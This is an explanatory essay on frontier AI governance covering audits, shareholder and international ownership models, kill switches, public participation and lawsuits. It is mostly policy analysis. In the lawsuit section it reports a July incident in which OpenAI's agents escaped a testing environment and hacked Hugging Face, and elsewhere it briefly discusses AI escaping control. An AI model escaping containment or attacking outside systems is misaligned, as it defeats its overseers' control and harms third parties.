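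A good auditor needs to see things that the public can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for giving AI auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information", as auditors have in other industries, so that outsiders can rely on their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had some access of this kind at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. An outsider with only public information would have struggled to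 establish this.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing doesn't show that METR's work caused the announcement.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers of the assessment saw the conclusion without it. Anthropic said that publishing the evidence could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, since a study of what speeds up AI research might well help a competitor speed up its own. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers would have no way to tell the difference.

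Companies can show regulators details of an audit that they withhold from rivals. In Illinois, officials will be able to read audit reports, while the public sees only a summary. Anthropic's June proposal, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have evaluators read unredacted risk reports and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. Secrecy alone doesn't make an audit worthless, since shareholders accept financial audits without reading every invoice. But financial auditors follow detailed standards and can be sued when they fail. Business groups told the California legislature that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standard procedures.

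Like other private testers, METR needs a company's permission to test its models again, which gives it a reason to be tactful. METR still contradicted Anthropic in public, but a less established evaluator might not have.

### What verification still needs

Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues examine how to implement SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose what they do, and relies on public bodies to verify it. Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step, but think California still needs better ways to evaluate AI, more information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

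They also point to choices the state has yet to settle, including how detailed a company's safety framework should be. Auditors need that detail, because a company that promises only to "test for dangerous capabilities" can hardly fail an audit. If it promises to run a named set of tests on every model and delay any that exceeds a stated score, an auditor can check whether it did.

A state can learn from incident reports that an audit was wrong. If a model that passed its audit in March helps someone hack a hospital in June, a state agency can ask what the auditor missed. Without such reports, the chance of catching a lenient auditor may be too low to deter anyone.

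Faster AI research would make annual audits less useful. If progress has doubled in speed, a company's models change about as much in six months as they used to in a year, so an audit goes out of date sooner. Newsom's order asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on placing IVOs inside frontier companies, which would let them follow a model through its development. It also asked whether IVOs should verify companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and about a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

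Auditors who work inside a company every day may find it harder to stay independent of it, and few people have the right skills for the job. By the time the Carnegie report came out, for example, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI, and another writer had joined California's emergency services office. The report discloses all of these moves. A strict ban on moving between auditors and developers would reduce conflicts of interest, but it might also leave California with too few qualified auditors.

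## Would shared ownership of AI developers work better than regulation?

Auditors and regulators judge an AI company's decisions from outside, while shareholders help choose the people who make those decisions and receive part of the profit. Some proposals would therefore govern advanced AI partly through ownership, or through a project that several countries run together. These proposals mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any economically useful task more cheaply than a person can.

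### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies continue developing AGI without being nationalized, that people and governments everywhere be able to buy shares in them, and that each company's home country regulate it.

In the one-company version, a single American firm sells shares worldwide. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest governments' money, could buy large stakes, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit everyone would own some shares too. The US government could subsidise the firm, keep advanced chips from its competitors and let it buy those competitors. This would put the firm far enough ahead that it could pause development for months to fix a safety problem and still keep its lead.

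The several-company version omits these favours and is closer to how the industry works now. Competition limits what any one company can do to the world, but it also makes a cautious company less able to prevent harm, since a rival may sell the product it refused to sell. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions.

In both, the host government can block a release or halt development until a company meets its safety standards. Open Global Investment is therefore more an alternative to nationalisation than to regulation. Bostrom calls ownership only half of the picture and leaves the rules to governments. He also expects rule-making to be too slow if AI improves very fast, so officials might then have to work inside the company.

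The industry has moved towards the several-company version since he wrote. In June 2025, ordinary investors could not buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI may go public as early as 2027.

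### Why 40% of the shares may bring 21% of the votes

A company can issue classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Bostrom gives the example of shares with one, ten and 1,000 votes each, though he would like both votes and profits to be widely spread.

Suppose an AI company has 100 shares. Foreign investors own 40 and domestic investors own 50, with one vote per share. The founders own the other 10, with ten votes per share.

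| Holder | Shares | Votes per share | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | 40 | 1 | 40 | 21.1% |
| Domestic investors | 50 | 1 | 50 | 26.3% |
| Founders | 10 | 10 | 100 | 52.6% |
| Host state | 0 | none | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100 | | 190 | 100% |

The founders win every vote with a tenth of the shares, because each of their shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carries one. If foreign investors bought out all the domestic investors, they would own 90% of the company and still lose by 90 votes to 100. At ten votes a share, the founders keep their majority as long as they own more than one share in eleven. At 1,000 votes a share, they would have 91% of the votes with only 1% of the company.

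Suppose the founders and all the investors want to release a new model. The host state can forbid the release even though it owns no shares, and shareholders cannot overrule it by voting. The state has less power to make an unwilling company act, although the Defense Production Act lets the American government require companies to accept and prioritise its orders.

Even the 21% overstates foreign investors' influence. Shareholders mainly elect directors, and they rarely vote on something like whether to release a product.

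Anthropic's real arrangement gives a similar result. Its seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). But they control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. An independent trust elects most of the board. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but outside investors cannot, however many shares they buy.

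Elon Musk controls SpaceX. He had 85.1% of the votes when the company filed to list in May, because he owned nearly all the shares that carry ten votes each, according to investingLive (2026). Officials who run public pension funds in California and New York had already objected to the plan, Fortune (2026) reports.

There is a safety argument for founder control. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. One such decision might be to delay a new model by six weeks. If thousands of investors who bought shares to make money held the votes, they could replace directors who delayed models too often. Wider voting would make the company more representative, but it might also make the company less willing to pause for safety.

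### Forethought's international project

Governments could instead own the developer together. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a project modelled on Intelsat, through which countries jointly built a satellite network. This project is meant to be the only one in the world building AGI, whereas the Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues would mainly bring AI to countries that lack it.

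The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁷ operations that the project hadn't approved. It would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and might pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

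The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

Votes are proportional to ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone and block any decision. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Together, the founders hold 67% of the votes, just enough to make major decisions without anyone else.

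The check on American power is weaker than it looks. The United States has 52% of the votes only if every share counts. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, it would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It would then need only the consent of five other founders, a condition missing from the draft treaty attached to the proposal.

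Forethought also suggests physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If it is technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of them would have to agree to unlock the model. These checks may matter more than the voting rules, because a government prepared to seize the data centres would probably ignore a vote against it.

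Forethought supports shared ownership only tentatively and expects to be wrong about many of the details. It thinks a single project would face less pressure to race than regulated private companies and might keep its models more secure, but would concentrate more power and probably innovate less.

### An organisation that controls the computers

A more radical proposal would give an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources most of the computing power used to train and run frontier AI. The organization would gather the chips at a few guarded sites, develop AI there, and let member states use the AI for approved purposes under monitoring. Members would share the technologies that the AI produced. Over time, countries would receive quotas of computing power based on population and need.

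The organisation's executive would start with strong powers, like those of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the early 1950s to oversee those industries jointly. Separately from the executive, roughly 30% of member states could switch off the computers in an emergency, so a government could not protect a dangerous project just by keeping a majority on its side. The sites would be far from cities so that states could destroy them as a last resort if someone captured the organisation.

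| Design | Who owns | Who votes | Who can stop development | Who receives the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment, one company | Investors worldwide | Shareholders, perhaps with extra votes for founders | The company or the host state | Shareholders, and governments through tax |
| Open Global Investment, several companies | Investors worldwide, in each company | Each company's shareholders | The host state; a company can stop only itself | Shareholders, governments through tax, and customers through lower prices |
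| International project | United States 52%, other founders 15%, others the rest | Countries, by ownership | The United States by vote; founders by kill switch | Owners, including countries that stay out of the race |
| Shared computing organisation | Unsettled, but the organisation controls the chips | Member states | The organisation, or about 30% of members | Member states, through quotas and shared technology |

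### Unequal wealth

Bostrom's main argument against nationalisation is that it would exclude almost everyone. If the US government owned the only AGI project, the roughly 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States would have no stake in it.

He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, which is 1 minus the American share of world population (0.042). He estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so than the American-only option.

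This works for profits but not necessarily for control. If seven founders have 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic, and the other shares are owned as unequally as shares worldwide, the coefficient for votes is between 0.95 and 0.96, about the same as for nationalisation. Bostrom's model would beat nationalisation on control as well as money only if founders gave up most of their extra votes.

Shared ownership would also require poorer countries to find the money to buy shares. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so 1% of the company cost around $13 billion. Many poor countries' governments spend less than that in a year. Bostrom accepts that those countries' citizens would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under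 the realistic alternatives. Charities and public funds could buy shares on their behalf, and governments could tax the profits.

Forethought's project would give poorer countries a small ownership share for free. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 1% if it stayed out of the race to build advanced AI.

Another objection, summarised in *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), concerns fairness. The computer engineer Wei Dai complained that Bostrom's model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom replied that the economy does not generally tie profits to people's effect on that risk, and that it might be wrong to punish people afterwards for following the existing rules. He preferred moral criticism, and said that higher taxes would fit his model unless they came close to 100%. This is a reasonable defence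 of people who have already invested, but it doesn't remove the incentive for someone deciding today whether to start another AI company.

### Would the host state keep its promises?

A government has more reason to seize an AI company as the company becomes more profitable or more important to the country's military. Investors who expect a seizure will pay less for the shares, and foreign governments will be less willing to depend on the company.

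Bostrom suggests several protections. The host government could promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad. Other countries could hold digital keys and send regular signals that keep the data centres running. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed signals from at least four, any six countries could shut them down by stopping their signals, but no country could do it alone.

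He also hopes that politicians and business leaders who own shares would oppose seizure. They probably would, but they might oppose expensive safety rules for the same reason. Keeping assets abroad causes a similar problem, because if the American government can't seize a data centre, it also can't easily switch it off if the model inside turns out to be dangerous.

Property law may still be more reliable than a promise between governments. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended this cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb. A later American statute can override a treaty, but the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign ones, when it takes their property.

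Compensation does not restore anyone's say over the technology. A government can also take control without taking any shares. When one suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, the investors' holdings did not change.

Critics of Bostrom's model said that the American government could no longer make believable promises. According to Algon, he replied that this makes the model less likely to happen but not less desirable, and that investors still want American bonds. Bonds are a weak comparison, because a government that reliably repays its debts so that it can borrow again might still seize a technology it thinks could win a war.

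### Two vetoes are better than one, if they disagree

Bostrom argues that his model spreads power because a company and its host government would both have to approve an action before it happened. A nationalised project would need only the government's approval, and could be kept secret. Even Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

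Two vetoes help only when the people who hold them want different things. A company that wants profit and a government that wants to stay ahead of China could both favour a reckless release. The one-company version makes this more likely, because the government would have helped the company crush its competitors and promised not to nationalise it.

Readers online asked what would happen under the model if a company used its own AI to seize power, or if an AI escaped human control. Bostrom answered that the host government could watch the company closely to prevent a power grab, and that every governance model faces the risk of an AI escaping. One critic disagreed, arguing that an international agreement to halt development would prevent dangerous systems from being built at all. Bostrom accepts that his model would be the wrong choice for someone who wants to stop AGI completely, but he thinks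 researchers are more likely to make AI safe than governments are to shut it down.

Another reader worried that an AGI company's owners would become too powerful for anyone to replace the arrangement later. Bostrom intends the arrangement only for the period before AI far surpasses people, and hopes that better institutions will follow. But he gives no date or event at which the shareholders would have to hand over control. Forethought's treaty does set a deadline, at least on paper, requiring its members to make new arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

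Forethought's project and the shared computing organisation would both concentrate power more than competing companies do now. Both rely on members to restrain each other, which should work better than trusting one government, unless the strongest member can simply ignore the others' voting rights and kill switches.

### Would rival states join?

A Chinese state fund that bought 20% of the company in the example would have 20 of the 190 votes, or 10.5%. It might get fewer or none, because the United States reviews foreign investments and can block them or restrict voting rights. The American government could also refuse to let the company sell its best AI to China. Bostrom concedes that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects. He thinks shares might make those projects seem a little less urgent, and might be enough to persuade the rivals if everyone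 came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

Forethought would invite China to join, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. But even if China bought the entire 23% for sale, it would not have the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. It would have to stop its own frontier training in return for a minority stake in an American-led project. The two countries' new incident channel requires far less of either country.

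The shared computing organisation offers China more, since quotas based partly on population would give it plenty of computing power. For the same reason, it would require the largest concessions from the United States. The proposal's author suggests that countries such as France and Britain could apply pressure by announcing in advance which AI developments they would treat as threats. They might respond first with trade restrictions, then with cyberattacks and sabotage, and finally with missile strikes on data centres.

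Readers asked whether a strike would start a nuclear war. The author replied that a strike would come only after milder measures had failed, and that Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without a nuclear response. But those two countries were already at war, so the comparison is weak evidence that a peacetime missile attack on the United States wouldn't lead to nuclear war. The author is also unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm.

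Others thought negotiations would take a decade. The author pointed out that the Coal and Steel Community went from a French announcement in May 1950 to working institutions in the summer of 1952. But its members were six neighbouring countries, and none had to give up a lead like the one American AI companies have.

Smaller countries may get more influence from the goods they supply than from any stakes they could afford to buy in AI developers. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold supplies unless the United States shared control of AGI. The United States could retaliate because ASML's machines contain American technology, so the threat would be more credible if several supplier countries made it together.

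## How much power do civil society and the public have?

Most people affected by advanced AI own no shares in the companies that build it and have no vote in the countries where those companies are based. Companies and governments have sometimes asked these people for their views. The power this gives them depends on whether anyone has to act on their answers, and on what they can do if nobody does. Researchers have developed a way to judge each.

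### Six levels of public control

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades decisions by how much power the usual decision-maker, such as a company's management, has passed to a democratic process. A process counts as democratic if participants are equals at some essential stage, as in an election or a citizens' assembly picked by lottery. The example in the table, rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people, comes from this paper.

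| Level | Role of the democratic process | Rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Management writes the rules |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel makes recommendations, and management interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Writes a decision that applies by default | The panel writes the rules, and management can change or veto them only on terms fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Management must apply the panel's rules if they are feasible |
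| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically | A panel meets whenever a set condition is met, such as a plan to deploy a new model |
| L5 | Controls the process itself | Democratic bodies that check one another decide when and how panels meet |

A higher level isn't always better, because a binding decision by a badly informed panel is still a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can really bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether the company should remove particular posts, reaches L4 because its rulings are regular and binding, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public.

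AI companies' own experiments with public input, mostly from 2023 and 2024, gave away much less power. In 2023, Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its model, Claude. It merged duplicates, reworded some principles and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses to train a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues rate this as arguably L1. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles in advance.

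Meta's Community Forums on AI were meant to be representative, but they only informed the company's decisions. OpenAI paid outside teams to research democratic methods. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries on how its models should behave and changed some of its rules in response, but it chose which changes to make.

### The power to object

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that consultations run by companies will spread power very far. The company picks the participants and the questions, and may leave out anything that threatens its business. They put more weight on whether people can challenge a decision without being invited to.

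To object effectively, people need to be able to organise. Most complaint procedures for AI systems deal with one person at a time, so a hundred people with the same problem may each have to pursue it alone. Power also has to be divided among several bodies, so that a group that gets nowhere with one can try another. Objectors also need information that doesn't come from the company, such as independent audits and public incident reports, and a right to request documents.

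Australia's "robodebt" scheme, in which the government unlawfully demanded repayment from welfare recipients, shows these conditions working together. No single channel exposed the whole problem. Recipients complained and campaigned online, a whistleblower helped the press break the story, and lawyers brought class actions. An ombudsman, several Senate committees and finally a royal commission investigated.

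The two tests can give different results. A citizens' assembly whose decisions nobody could appeal would reach L3 but do badly on contestability. A minister who decides alone is at L0, but courts, journalists and opposition parties may make the decision easy to challenge.

### How the EU drafted its code for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a good case for both tests because so many people took part and left a record of complaints. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing helps them show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act gives the companies that build the models a leading role in writing the code and everyone else a supporting one. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Act says only that the EU's AI Office "may encourage" other groups to participate.

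The European Commission reported that nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting in September 2024, including academics, independent experts, and representatives of companies and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and received 354 written comments on their first draft.

Campaigners soon objected that some participants had much better access than others. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. It found that companies building models had their own workshops with the experts. Nearly half of the companies invited were American. About 350 other organisations were limited to larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted on which to ask, and couldn't unmute themselves. Sources said they never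 received the minutes of the company workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible.

That draft, from March 2025, was weaker in several places. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" moved from the list of risks that companies must check for to a list of optional ones. Google and Microsoft had both asked for this, in identical wording. The draft also replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on other people's datasets with one to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing various risks to fundamental rights had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*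 reports. Reporters Without Borders left the talks on 2 April over what it called the industry's "overwhelming influence" and the lack of safeguards for the right to information, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*.

The sequence of events doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, and the investigators campaign against corporate influence. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other groups heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but the number of organisations is a poor measure of influence when one side can talk to the drafters directly.

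The companies could also refuse to sign. One civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without them, so the drafters had to offer them enough to sign. But the code could go ahead if a campaign group walked out.

The final version of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice came out in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said the code included important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but also important concessions to the companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He and other members of the Parliament criticised late cuts to public transparency. The human rights group WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, called the code a significant step forward but objected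 to the closed-door talks with industry. By March 2026, 24 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

This was L1 at most on the Democracy Levels. Participants informed the experts, but the Commission and a board of member states had the final say. It may not even count as a democratic process, because the participants were not equals at any essential stage.

The code does somewhat better on contestability, mainly because power was divided. Members of the European Parliament could protest publicly, and campaigners complained to the EU's ombudsman about the Commission's consultants, as Euronews (2025) reported. Organising was harder. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never received one, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards. Access to information was the weakest point,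 because outsiders learned about the companies' requests largely from leaks.

### What developers do when nobody makes them consult

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice on participation with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

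Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended participation partly to shift decision-making power towards the people affected. Only 11% of the practitioners gave this as a reason for involving people. More common reasons were to understand what people needed (58%) and to make the product easier to use (48%).

The people they involved were mostly users. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Outsiders usually came in late, to test a prototype, and none of the ten interviewees described choosing a system's purpose together with the people it would affect. One had warned management about serious risks to a vulnerable group, and described the response as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

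These figures are rough, because four per cent of 130 is about five people and 99 of the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Kallina and colleagues did not find that developers were significantly more likely to involve a group they expected to affect, but a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference. The study covers AI developers in general, so frontier companies may behave differently. Still, the results are more worrying because the interviewees were probably more sympathetic to participation than most of their colleagues.

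### More power as the risk rises

In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving outsiders more power as an AI system's risk increases. For low-risk systems, governments would hold hearings and invite public comments. For medium-risk systems, citizens' panels and workshops would hold structured discussions. For high-risk systems, groups including civil society, affected communities, researchers and industry would share the decision and have veto rights.

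Much then depends on how anyone measures risk. In the simplest version, a system gets a score from 0 to 1 for the harm it could do to democracy, how easily someone could exploit it, how easily the problem could spread, and how many people it would reach. The overall score is a weighted average:

score = (w₁ × impact) + (w₂ × exploitability) + (w₃ × replicability) + (w₄ × exposure), where the weights add up to 1.

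Above 0.6, a safety committee could demand design changes or an assessment with 15 to 30 days of consultation. Above 0.8, it could temporarily suspend the system.

Suppose a chatbot that targets voters scores 0.9 for impact and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 on the other three criteria. With equal weights its overall score is 0.75, so the committee can't suspend it. If impact gets a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the same chatbot scores 0.84 and the committee can suspend it. Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that such weights are political and want the groups to argue about them openly. If the groups can't agree, the most protective assessment from the affected communities would prevail.

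The choice of who speaks for those communities is therefore very important, and the proposal has no clear method for making it. A lottery would be fair if someone had a list of everyone affected, but for a general-purpose model that list could include most of the world. Established charities are easier to find, though their staff answer to boards and donors. If the government appointed the representatives, it could pick people who agreed with it.

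The veto is also weaker than it sounds, and closer to a right of appeal. Affected communities could petition for an independent review, after which the committee would have to reconsider and the company would have to show that it had reduced the risk.

Giving each group a true veto could block many releases. Suppose seven groups each have a 10% chance of objecting to a release, independently of the others. About 52% of releases (1 − 0.9⁷) would then be blocked, because at least one group would object. If it took two groups to block a release, as it does for changes to ICANN's fundamental bylaws, the figure would fall to about 15%. Real groups often object to the same things, which would lower the first figure, but a group might also use its veto to bargain for something unrelated.

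Cohen and Suzor add that people who can overrule others have little reason to explain themselves. In 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving clear reasons to staff and investors, whose pressure soon brought him back. Requiring written reasons for a veto would help, as would testing the scoring system. Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to test it on past cases such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

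### Taking the companies to court

Civil society groups that have no seat or veto can still sue. On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced AI. The four are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

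The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. The groups argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's computer systems. They cite the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Cohen and Suzor had warned that courts often want proof of a concrete injury, which makes it hard to sue over a disaster that hasn't happened. The non-profits say they have already suffered such an injury, because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI. The companies may also argue that the decision isn't for a judge. The plaintiff in an earlier, Hawaii-focused suit against OpenAI argued in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that a federal court was an appropriate venue, because the suit only asked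 the company to follow safety standards it had publicly endorsed.

If the non-profits won, the order would freeze the five companies at different levels, so the leader would stay ahead of the other four. Developers outside the case could keep going. A win would also let four unelected organisations change the course of an industry, but they would first have to persuade a judge that the companies had broken an existing law, and the companies could appeal.

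A lawsuit can put pressure on a company before any ruling. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The July hack had already given OpenAI a reason to pause, so it is unclear how much the lawsuit mattered. Florida's request was still pending in November.

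### When to limit participation

Open processes tend to attract people with time, money and strong opinions. Cohen and Suzor cite a study that found that well-connected citizens exploited the rules and the same people kept dominating on Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, two online platforms for public decision-making. The UN's consultation on AI had a similar weakness because it included only those who chose to write in. Anthropic avoided this by recruiting a roughly representative panel, but the panel included only Americans, and people use Claude in many other countries.

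Participation also takes time. The EU code was late, yet civil society groups complained of short deadlines and drafts that arrived without notice. More time would have made the process fairer but delayed the code further. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some people who praised the drafting as inclusive thought its speed and technical difficulty kept others out. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes needn't be slow if someone invests in better ones, perhaps using AI to help participants find common ground.

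Adding seats to policy discussions can make capture by big technology companies worse. A source at one non-profit said that these companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. If every new working group is open to everyone, the companies can send someone to each, while a small charity has to choose which to attend.

The more demanding kinds of participation are therefore best saved for decisions that need them. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for them is strongest when a decision burdens other people, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. The level of risk a company may accept before releasing a powerful model meets all three conditions. The layout of its app does not, nor does an urgent security repair, where public debate could reveal the weakness to attackers.

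Some improvements wouldn't require more seats. The AI Office could have published a list of participants and the minutes of the company workshops, with trade secrets removed. Cohen and Suzor suggest letting members of standards bodies publish dissenting opinions. A dissent on the third draft of the EU's code could have shown member states which protections had been removed and who had objected, before they approved the final version.

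## Can AI help people with opposed interests reach agreement?

Public consultations are slow partly because somebody has to read what everyone said and find wording that most of them can accept. AI can now do some of this work. The best-studied tool is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on members of the British public, who lost nothing if they failed to agree. Governments and AI companies often have a lot to lose, so the results may not carry over to them.

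### How the machine writes a statement

Five people each have five minutes to write a short opinion in private on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to one another. A language model reads all five opinions and drafts 16 statements that the group might accept. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. The software treats these predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce a few winning statements.

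The five people then rank those statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the top-ranked one. The machine uses the critiques to draft new statements, which the people also rank. Finally, they choose between the top-ranked original and the top-ranked revision. A round takes about 15 minutes.

People make the final choice, but the second model selects which drafts they see. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the model infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that these predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English, who might then never see a draft they would have liked.

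Both the simulated election and the real one use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose the question is whether AI companies should publish their safety test results, and there are three drafts:

- A: publish everything
- B: publish a summary and give regulators the rest
- C: publish nothing

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
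| Ben | A | B | C |
| Chloe | A | B | C |
| Dev | C | B | A |
| Ella | B | C | A |

Draft A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A wins. Sometimes no draft beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win, and favours the draft with the stronger chains.

A wins here even though Dev and Ella both like it least and nobody puts B last. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Schulze method is a poor way to find common ground because even a slight majority can override a minority. The paper proposes giving every group the power to block drafts in proportion to its size. Under this rule, 40% of the voters can block a draft if they all prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. Dev and Ella are 40% of the voters and prefer two of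 the three drafts, or 67%, to A, so they can block it. Ana, Ben and Chloe can block C in the same way, which leaves B.

In tests with simulated voters, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method could choose statements that a sizeable group would have blocked. The tests did not measure how often this happens with real people.

### What the 2024 study found

More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments, which ran in 2023. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for writing statements their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

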